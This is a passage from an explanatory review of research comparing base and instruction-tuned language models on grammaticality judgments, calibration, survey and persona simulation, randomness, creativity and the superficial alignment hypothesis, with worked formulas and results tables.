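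A researcher can instead ask the model whether a sentence is grammatical. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared asking questions with measuring probabilities directly, using six models. The tests covered word prediction, grammar and plausibility, such as whether an archer is more likely to release an arrow or an interview. Measuring probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking. The two methods also agreed less as the question moved further from simple word prediction.

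Hu and Levy were responding to linguists who had asked GPT-3 or ChatGPT about sentences, received bad answers and concluded that the models lacked the grammar. They argued that a model can contain grammatical information but fail to produce it when asked, much as a person can speak correctly without being able to explain the rule. Their experiment does not measure the effect of tuning, because five of the six models had some form of instruction tuning and the experiment included no matched pairs of base and tuned models.

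Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, did test matched pairs. They used BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English minimal pairs, on which a majority vote of 20 people is right 88.6% of the time. The models' accuracy was:

| Model | Probability, base | Probability, tuned | Question, base | Question, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
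| Llama 3 70B | 79.6% | 77.1% | 73.6% | 88.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 82.5% | 82.3% | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2 57B | 80.4% | 79.7% | 89.0% | 86.8% |

Tuning slightly lowered the accuracy of sentence probabilities in all three pairs. It greatly improved Llama's answers to questions but not the other two models' answers. The Qwen2 base model already answered better than people did, so a model doesn't need instruction tuning to answer such questions. Instruction-like text in its pretraining data may have helped.

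These results look very different from Hu and Levy's, partly because the models were larger and partly because Ide and colleagues scored the answers differently. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 95% for the good sentence and 90% for the bad one. Ide and colleagues count this pair as correct because "Yes" is likelier for the good sentence. When Hu and Levy asked about single sentences, they required "No" to be likelier than "Yes" for the bad one, so the same model would get it wrong. A general bias towards "Yes" therefore lowers a model's score under Hu and Levy's method but not under Ide and colleagues'.

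Context can also restore some of the accuracy that sentence probabilities lose after tuning. When Ide and colleagues put "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence, the tuned Llama's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 83.5%, within a point of its base model's. For Qwen2, though, the base model gained much more than the tuned one, and the gap between them widened from 0.7 to 3.8 points.

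More recent benchmarks found an effect in the same direction. *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which separates pairs made of common words from pairs made of rare ones, reports that tuning consistently lowered the accuracy of sentence probabilities. It suggests that a tuned model's probability for a bare sentence partly reflects how well the sentence fits a dialogue. *UrBLiMP* (2025) found that the base versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters significantly outperformed the tuned versions on Urdu minimal pairs.

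Whether probabilities or questions work better depends on the model's size. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Probabilities were more accurate than questions for models below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate from 70 billion up. This fits *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024), which argues that understanding the question is an extra task that small models often fail.

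Even where both methods were accurate, they often disagreed about individual pairs. Song and colleagues measured the agreement between methods with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and found about 0.25. They also found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a near-identical model, such as one trained from a different random start, so there was no evidence that the answers reveal that model's probabilities in particular.

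Prompting a model therefore can't recover probabilities that its developer keeps private. Hu and Levy note that two days before their paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped letting users choose which tokens' probabilities to obtain from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Asking a closed model about grammar shows how well it answers, but a wrong answer doesn't show what its probabilities would have been.

### How often is a confident answer right?

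Probabilities can also express how sure a model is. A model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. It sorts N answers into M bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 26 are right. The accuracies are 75% and 65%, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

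A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The model in the example is right 71% of the time overall, so if it gave every answer 71% confidence, its ECE would be zero. Researchers often also report the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which penalises a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

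By 2022, researchers had found that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report then showed that RLHF made calibration worse. Few developers have reported calibration since. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figures in reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Olmo 3.

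Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, attribute worse calibration to an earlier stage, fine-tuning on examples. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B and measured its ECE on ordinary text, facts and multiple-choice questions. Calibration generally got worse, and kept getting worse as they repeated the same examples. Alpaca, a set of examples written by a GPT model, harmed calibration more than an equally large set written by volunteers, whose answers were more varied. Applying reinforcement learning afterwards did not make calibration significantly worse.

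RLHF could have had a much larger effect than in that last result if it had involved training all the weights of a well-calibrated model. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the reinforcement learning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. In their own fine-tuning experiments, LoRA did much less damage than full training. Their RLHF model also started from one whose calibration had already suffered.

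### Why prediction calibrates and reward doesn't

The two kinds of training reward different levels of confidence. Imagine a group of questions that a model cannot tell apart, where answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right the other 30%. If the model gives A a probability of q, its average loss as a predictor is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, so the best predictor is calibrated. With a reward of 1 for each right answer, the average reward is

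0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 1, so the best-rewarded model always answers A, with 100% confidence and 70% accuracy. A KL penalty pulls it back towards the reference model, but not far if the penalty is weak. With a reference probability of 70% and β = 0.1, the formula for P* still gives A a probability of more than 99%.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) formalize the first half of this argument. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident. Lowering the probability of its top answer in all such cases would reduce its loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind, based only on its confidence, would reduce its loss. Whether base models are calibrated then depends on whether pretraining already makes these easy improvements. They assume that it does and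 support this with experiments.

They tested the calibration of meanings, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, usually with the help of another language model. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as right if that group matches the correct answer. For example, if 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris.

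In more than 650 experiments on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This included models with under a billion parameters, so a model doesn't have to know much to be calibrated. But many tuned models were overconfident.

Evidence on the dispute over training stages comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who tested Mistral 7B, a supervised fine-tuned version, and a version that also had DPO. The DPO model was badly calibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This agrees with the theory, because supervised fine-tuning still rewards prediction and DPO does not.

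This result may be compatible with that of Zhu and colleagues, because the theory predicts calibration only on text like the training data. A model that has seen the same narrow set of synthetic examples several times may be well calibrated on those examples but badly calibrated on other text. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore harm calibration, depending on the data and the length of training, while preference tuning pushes models towards overconfidence by design. Neither study shows how much each stage contributes to miscalibration in a current commercial model.

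Written reasoning also breaks calibration, even in base models. On mathematics problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it might account for only 60% of the samples. The theory requires a model to be able to estimate its likely answers before it starts writing, which it usually can't do when it has to work through a problem.

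To test this explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. The models were better calibrated where the add-ons predicted this well. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so developers could use it to spot poor calibration on questions that have no answer key.

### Tuning or the chat template?

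Most earlier tests gave tuned models a chat template and base models plain text, so part of the difference might have come from the format. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the two. They gave six matched pairs multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and read the probabilities of the letters A to D. Each tuned model answered once from the same plain prompt as its base model and once with its chat template. The ECE was:

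| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give the average increases as 13.1% for tuning and 2.7% for the template, but these are percentage points. Tuning alone tripled the error. The average Brier score also rose, from 0.153 to 0.217 and then 0.232, although the tuned models answered more questions correctly.

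Most of the damage is therefore in the weights and appears without any template. It ranges from 0.02 for the larger Llama to 0.32 for the smaller Gemma, so "tuned models are overconfident" is a poor guide to any particular model. In each family, the larger model was damaged less. The developers tuned their models in different ways, and without intermediate checkpoints the study can't show which stage or method caused the damage.

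### Whose answer is it?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then measured the models' confidence in each of the four options. They presented the options one at a time, either as the assistant's answer or as part of the user's message, and asked whether each was correct. They recorded confidence as the probability of "true", a stated percentage, or a choice from a scale running from "very low" to "very high".

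The tuned models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn. The average increase was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for the verbal scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, by 8, 11 and 22 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this *ownership bias*. They suggest that a model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give.

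The models had not chosen these answers, since the researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn, including the wrong ones. The position of the text raised the models' confidence. Fine-tuning may be enough to explain this, since it makes the assistant's marker a cue for good replies. Some of the difference may also come from wording, because the researchers wrote "your answer" in one version of the request for a percentage and "the answer" in the other.

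Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the options were in the assistant's turn, and from 135% to 243% when they were in the user's. A total of 300% means an average confidence of 75% in options that are right 25% of the time, so the ECE must be at least 0.5. Stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models with a chat template.

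In these tests, asking a tuned model for its confidence did not get around the damage tuning does to calibration, although earlier work had found that tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their probabilities. Moving the answer into the user's message improves the stated confidence without retraining, and it also reduced overconfidence on school mathematics, common misconceptions and MMLU questions without listed options. But it changes only the model's stated confidence, not its probabilities.

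## Can a tuned model still stand in for a varied population?

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask language models the questions instead. They usually write a prompt that describes a person, such as a 45-year-old Republican woman with a college degree, and ask the model to answer as that person would. They repeat this with a hundred or so descriptions, called *personas*, and count the answers.

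Calibration concerns questions with a right answer. Opinion survey questions have none, and researchers use them to learn what share of people choose each option. They can't estimate those shares from a model that always gives the most common answer, even if it correctly predicts what most people think.

### The right majority, the wrong distribution

Suppose a survey asks whether the government should spend less, the same or more on defence. The figures here are invented:

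| | Less | The same | More | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 34% | 15% | – |
| Model A | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.39 |
| Model B | 41% | 44% | 15% | 0.10 |
| Even guess | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.18 |

The last column is the *total variation distance* (TVD):

TVD(P, Q) = ½ × Σᵢ |P(i) − Q(i)|

Total variation distance is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. For model A it is ½ × (0.39 + 0.26 + 0.13) = 0.39. Model A's most common answer matches the public's majority answer, yet its distribution is further from the public's than an even split would be. Model B's distribution is much closer, even though its most common answer is wrong.

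### Where people agree and where they don't

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets of human answers into one benchmark. They include opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. One part has 7,167 questions about each dataset's participants as a whole, and another has 6,343 about particular groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. The score compares a model with an even guess:

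S = 100 × (1 − TVD of the model / TVD of an even guess)

A perfect prediction scores 100 and an even guess scores 0. In the example, model B would score 45 and model A −113. (The real benchmark divides by the even guess's average TVD over a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people split evenly.)

The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. The best general-purpose base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Most of the larger tuned models scored higher than their base models, but the advantage depended on how divided people were. Hu and colleagues measured division by *normalised entropy*, the Shannon index of the answers divided by its maximum, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the options are equally popular. Across 13 matched pairs, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain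 shrank steadily as entropy rose, reached zero at about 0.8 and became a loss above that. With three options, a split of 65%, 22% and 13% has an entropy of 0.8, so base models can do better even when there is a clear majority.

Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to the mode-seeking direction of the KL divergence, the explanation that GX-Chen and colleagues reject. The comparison between base and tuned models also mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of the measurement method. The researchers read the probabilities of the option letters for base models but asked tuned models to state percentages, because tuned models' letter probabilities often scored far below zero. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 13.8 as a base model, −20.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 9.4 after DPO. DPO may have restored some knowledge of public opinion, or it may just have made the model better at writing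 down sensible percentages.

A base model could also do well on divided questions without having learned anything about them, because spreading its answers evenly is nearly right whenever people are evenly split.

### Are base models just guessing evenly?

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found that base models come close to guessing evenly among the options. They gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, and measured the probability each model assigned to each option letter. People's answers split almost evenly on the question about sex, while most people answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. Each model's answers were about equally spread out on both questions.

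Much of the difference between models came from a preference for particular letters, especially "A". Averaging each model's answers over different orders of the options corrects for this preference. After this correction, the base models' answers were nearly uniform, regardless of the question or the model's size.

Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question than base models' did, but they were not consistently closer to the census. Tuning clearly brought answers closer to it only in larger models. GPT-4's answers came closest, but they were closer to the census than to an equal split among the answer options on only 6 of the 25 questions.

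This also undermines some claims about whose opinions a model reflects. A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in two collections of opinion surveys. A base model's apparent similarity to a group such as moderate voters may therefore not reflect its training data.

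However, their standard prompt contained only a question and its options, so it did not specify whose answers the model should reproduce. Option letters may also be a poor way to measure what a base model has learned from ordinary text, where people give opinions in sentences.

### Answering as a person, or estimating for a population

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoided option letters when they tested whether models can answer as people do. They argue that earlier results conflict because researchers treated two tasks as one. In *emulation*, the model answers as one person, and researchers count many such answers to get the distribution. In *estimation*, the model states what percentage of the population would choose each option.

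They tested three matched pairs on 59 four-option questions about economic issues from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. Each model simulated the general public and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, Protestants and people with high incomes.

For emulation, base models continued an interview transcript. To simulate a Democrat, the researchers added an earlier exchange in which the participant said "I am a Democrat." They instructed tuned models to answer as a Democrat, and ran them at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. Each model wrote 100 free-text answers per question without being given the options, and another language model matched the answers to the options. For estimation, tuned models wrote out percentages, while base models completed a partly written list of percentages.

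The researchers used TVD and a second measure, *Wasserstein distance*, which also counts how far answers have to move along an ordered scale. In the defence example, model B has 10% too many answers at "the same" and 10% too few at "less", which are neighbours, so both distances are 0.10. If the surplus were at "more" instead, the TVD would still be 0.10 but the Wasserstein distance would be 0.20. The average errors were:

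| Model | Emulation, TVD | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, TVD | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, tuned | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
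| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Even guess | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

In every pair, the base model emulated every group better than the tuned model did. The tuned models' answers stayed similar despite the high temperature, sharing 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences with one another as the base models' answers did.

But the base models were not especially accurate. By TVD, they beat a uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons. By Wasserstein distance they did so in 20, which suggests that their wrong answers tended to fall near the right ones. Some of the error is due to chance, since with about 80 usable answers per question and four equally popular options, even a perfect emulator would have a TVD of about 0.08.

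The differences between groups are stronger evidence that base models do more than guess evenly, since a model that guessed evenly would show no such differences. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the distance between each pair of groups in the models' answers and in real answers. The rank correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.61 to 0.75 for base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for tuned ones. Base models made the gaps about 70% of their real size, while tuned models made them about twice their real size, so that simulated Democrats and Republicans differed more than real ones do.

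In the two larger pairs, the tuned model was better at estimation than the base model, and its estimate was also closer to the public than the base model's emulation. The 7B pair was roughly tied at estimation. A researcher who needs only the percentages therefore has little reason to use a base model of the larger sizes, but one who needs the answers themselves, for simulated interviews or discussions, still has a reason to use one.

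Some of the gap in emulation may come from the prompts, since continuing an interview transcript is a different task from following an instruction to play a role. The researchers also discarded the base models' unusable answers, which made up 13% to 21% of the total. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model answers as an assistant imitating a Democrat, which reduces many possible people to one character. They acknowledge that a plain loss of variety could produce the same results.

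### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

The gap between emulation and estimation appears even when a prompt specifies the distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, and when they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The model used the instruction only to find the more likely option. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

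A higher temperature can't realistically fix this. In the 70–30 task, the log-probabilities of A and B differed by 14.75. At temperature T the odds are exp(14.75/T), so odds of 7 to 3 would require

T = 14.75 / log(7/3) ≈ 17

OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

Jang and colleagues then compared three matched pairs of base and tuned models on five target distributions. The average TVD rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. In OLMo 2 7B it rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further pretraining on trillions of tokens did not raise TVD in a Qwen2.5 model, which scored 0.17.

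The base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models had none, which could explain part of the difference. A second experiment removes this problem. The researchers kept the prompt fixed and added a fraction α of the weight changes from tuning to the base model:

weights = base + α × (tuned − base)

For Qwen2.5, the average TVD rose from 0.20 at α = 0 to 0.29 at 0.5, 0.46 at 1 and 0.52 at 1.25, which exaggerates the tuning. This is good evidence that the changes in the weights cause the failure.

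The paper's title is still too sweeping. The tuned Llama came within 0.02 of the 70–30 target, closer than its base model, and every base model missed both of the harder five-option targets by more than 0.20.

GPT-4o described the same targets almost perfectly, with an average TVD of 0.03, but the prompt had already stated the percentages, so real opinions are a better test. On 100 Pew questions with five options, counting GPT-4o's answers for 100 personas gave an average TVD of 0.46, while a single request for the population's percentages gave 0.22. That request closely resembles verbalized sampling, which scored 0.23. Personas drawn from the people who had answered each question did no better, at 0.48. Even on the 25 questions where the model's descriptions were least accurate, they were more accurate than the persona method.

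When Jang and colleagues repeated combinations of persona and question 50 times each, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57% of them. Each persona consisted of six facts, such as age, income and party. Thousands of people who share those facts would disagree with one another, even if any one of them might give the same answer 50 times.

For studies that need one answer per persona, shuffling the options, varying the wording of the question and moving the persona to different parts of the prompt reduced the TVD from 0.46 to 0.36. The correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans also rose from 0.57 to 0.68, so the method did more than add noise. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words didn't help. Nobody has explained why reordering the options changes an answer that is otherwise nearly fixed.

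### Random numbers, games and poems

Survey simulation is one of several tasks that need unpredictable answers. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7, while the base models favoured it only slightly. Raising the temperature until the tuned models' next-token entropy at least matched the base model's did not spread their choices as evenly as the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to text that wasn't a valid number.

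When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, three of the four tuned 70B models used the different numbers more equally overall than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. Random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeats, and only about one in 650 contains none. The base models also produced three repeats most often, while every tuned model most often produced none.

This predictability is costly in games. West and Potts had each model play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that could see the probability of each of its moves and countered the likeliest. A player who chooses at random is safe from such an opponent. For the 70B models, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses was:

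| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, with DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The supervised stage caused most of the decline in performance in hide-and-seek, and DPO added to it. In rock-paper-scissors, the supervised model was only slightly worse than the base model, and DPO caused the larger drop. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base models did not consistently show.

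The evidence on creative writing is more limited. People compared four-line poems by three of the 70B models on four topics, with five poems per model and topic. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, a result with about a 1 in 81 chance if the models were equally good. It never won for pleasantness and won on only one topic for preference. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on such preferences would do little to reward originality. Counting only winners favours a model whose poems vary a lot, since one outstanding poem is enough to win a topic. The base model's poems had the lowest median rank for preference.

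### Training on survey answers

Researchers can also train a model directly for survey simulation. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes to subjects such as family, religion and politics. The training minimised the KL divergence between the distribution of a country's real answers and the model's probabilities for the option letters. The paper tested the models on countries and questions left out of the training, and scored the similarity between predicted and real answers, with 1 meaning identical distributions.

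Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B Base scored 0.765 and the Instruct version 0.613. Afterwards, Instruct scored 0.823 and Base 0.812. This shows that the base model's large advantage can disappear with suitable training, though a lead of 0.011 in one matched pair doesn't show that tuned models are better starting points.

The base model's advantage had little to do with knowledge of particular countries. When the researchers replaced the country in each prompt with a random one, the model's score before fine-tuning barely changed, from 0.765 to 0.764. It was ahead mainly because its answers were suitably spread out, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would predict. After fine-tuning, naming the wrong country lowered its score from 0.812 to 0.787, so the model had begun to use the country named in the prompt.

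Fine-tuning raised the base model's average score from 0.77 to 0.87 when questions from its training were asked about new countries, but only from 0.76 to 0.77 on new questions. The predictions of all the models, fine-tuned or not, varied less between countries than people's answers did.

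## Does the base model's behaviour survive beneath the tuning?

GPT-4o was better at describing how opinions divide in a population than at simulating those opinions, so tuning may change what a model does by default more than what it can do. The *superficial alignment hypothesis* holds more generally that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mostly selects a style of answer the base model could already give. ("Alignment" here means turning a base model into an assistant.) Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023, after they produced a good assistant by fine-tuning a model on only 1,000 examples.

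A thousand examples are too few to teach a model much about the world, but this is only indirect evidence that the base model's behaviour survives tuning. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) looks for direct evidence in individual tokens.

### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

In the test, a tuned model answers a question, always choosing the most likely token. At each position in the answer, the base model gets the question and the answer so far, and ranks every token in its vocabulary by probability. The position is *unshifted* if the base model ranks the tuned model's token first, *marginal* if second or third, and *shifted* if lower.

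Across 1,000 questions, the base model Llama 2 7B ranked 77.7% of its tuned version's tokens first and another 14.5% second or third. The remaining 7.8%, ranked lower, count as shifted. This is slightly more than the 5% to 7% that Lin and colleagues give for three matched pairs including this one. The shifted tokens mostly set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or began a refusal. Tokens that stated facts were mostly unshifted. In an answer about a dog breed, for example, "Chihuahua" was also the base model's first choice, given the words before it. The two models differed most in the first few tokens of an answer.

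This test helps the base model a lot by showing it the tuned model's words at every step. An answer of 400 tokens would contain about 30 shifted tokens, and on its own the base model would probably have diverged from the tuned model's answer at the first of them, if not earlier. The result shows that a base model can continue a good answer, but not that it would write one by itself.

The test also doesn't measure how probable the top token is. If tuning raises the top token's probability from 30% to 95%, the position still counts as unshifted, even though the base model would have sampled a different token there 70% of the time. A model could lose nearly all the variety in its output without any token counting as shifted.

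### Letting a small tuned model supply a few words

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *NUDGING*, used the finding to develop a method for generating answers. They noticed that base models tend to give their top token a low probability at positions where tuning changes the top token. On school mathematics problems, when Llama 2 70B gave its top token a probability below 10%, the tuned version had a different top token over 90% of the time. Only 11% of all positions fell below a 50% cut-off, but these included more than 80% of the positions where the top token changed.

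So they had a large base model write the answer, and whenever its top probability fell below a threshold, a small tuned model supplied the next word. Asked how many children failed to make a basketball team, Llama 2 70B alone gave a wrong number straight away. With a small tuned model contributing "Sure, I'd" and "So, let's", it worked through the steps and got the right one. The average scores on 11 benchmarks were:

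| Family | Large base model | Small tuned model | Large tuned model | Large base model with nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8% | 42.5% | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4% | 55.7% | 74.4% | 70.3% |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9% | 31.3% | 39.2% | 40.8% |

The small model supplied only about a tenth of the tokens, yet the two models together outperformed either one alone in every model family. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of words, the large Gemma base model scored 6.7% and the small tuned model 4.7%, but together they scored 86%, ahead of the large tuned model's 82%. Since both models mostly failed alone, the large base model probably already had the ability and needed the small model's tokens to bring it out.

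The base models' unaided scores exaggerate the improvement. The models got instructions without examples, and a 27-billion-parameter model that solves 6.7% of school mathematics problems is mostly failing to answer in the expected way. Fei and colleagues also picked the threshold that worked best for each family, so the narrow wins over large tuned models mean little. Still, much of what tuning adds on these benchmarks seems to come from getting the model to begin its answer in the right way.

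### Prompting a base model to act as an assistant

A prompt can produce some of the effects of tuning. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt, URIAL, with general instructions and three fixed examples. Each example answer acknowledges the question, gives detailed points and ends with a friendly summary. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat their tuned versions on a set of 1,000 instructions.

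Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tried the prompt on the smaller Llama 2 7B, which did less well. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics, had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5, and measured how many word stems five answers to the same question shared:

| Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Depth | Similarity between answers | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
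| Base | 2.21 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 37 |
| Base with URIAL | 4.00 | 3.18 | 0.23 | 203 |
| Tuned | 4.78 | 4.48 | 0.36 | 412 |

The prompt closed 70% of the gap in helpfulness and 57% of the gap in depth, but produced only about a third of the rise in similarity that came with tuning. On a second set of 50 open-ended questions, it closed 68% of the helpfulness gap and produced 57% of the rise in similarity. Some of that similarity may therefore be unnecessary for a helpful answer. But the tuned answers were still better, so the comparison doesn't show that a model could match their quality and keep the prompted model's variety.

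### Does one tuned answer contain several base answers?

Lake and colleagues argue that the loss of variety is mostly harmless. A base model might show *distributional pluralism*, answering "yes" in one sample and "no" in the next, while a tuned model shows *Overton pluralism*, covering the range of reasonable views in a single long answer.

To check whether tuning removes useful content, they compared each tuned answer with five from the base model. GPT-4 rated how fully the tuned answer covered each base answer's content, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of content that the tuned answer lacked tended to be unhelpful. On the controversial questions, the base model usually took one side and the tuned model usually presented both.

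This is convincing for requests for advice or information, though GPT-4 may undervalue points that an assistant would not normally make. It doesn't apply to fiction, because one story can't contain five others, or to simulated surveys, which need separate answers. It also doesn't explain why Olmo 3's correct solutions to mathematics problems became more alike.

Lake and colleagues then tried to make a base model reproduce a particular tuned model's answers. Their prompts contained example answers from the tuned model and hints about the content of the answer they wanted. With the best prompts, the base model's answers resembled the tuned model's as closely as the tuned model's answers resembled one another. Lake and colleagues conclude that current tuning captures useful behaviour from the base model without extending it. The hints weaken this conclusion. They describe the target answer,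 so part of the resemblance came from the prompt, and the experiment does not show that the base model would have produced the same content without them.

### Reasoning models

The evidence so far comes from chat models of 2023 and 2024. Training a model to reason at length might change it more deeply. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, write solutions, and measured how often smaller models from the same family would have ranked a different token first. Disagreement with a 1.5B base model or a 1.5B ordinary assistant fell to about 20% early in the solution, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. Disagreement between ordinary assistants and base models falls and remains low. The researchers conclude that reasoning is less superficial than following instructions.

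One of their models was about 20 times the size of the other, so the two were not a matched pair. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because the predictions of a 1.5B reasoning model differed much less from those of the 32B model. Most differences came at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". These words can affect the reasoning as well as the style, because a sentence that begins with "wait" often goes on to check the previous step, and the check may find a mistake.

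The figures also suggest that token agreement is a poor measure of whether two models have similar abilities. The 1.5B models agreed with the 32B reasoning model on 70% to 80% of tokens, even though they are less capable. Lin and colleagues found about the same share of agreement between Llama 2 7B and its tuned version.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured how much a few tokens can matter by comparing the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The next-token probabilities barely differed from the base model's at more than 98% of positions in SimpleRL and more than 83% in DAPO, which had no KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions.

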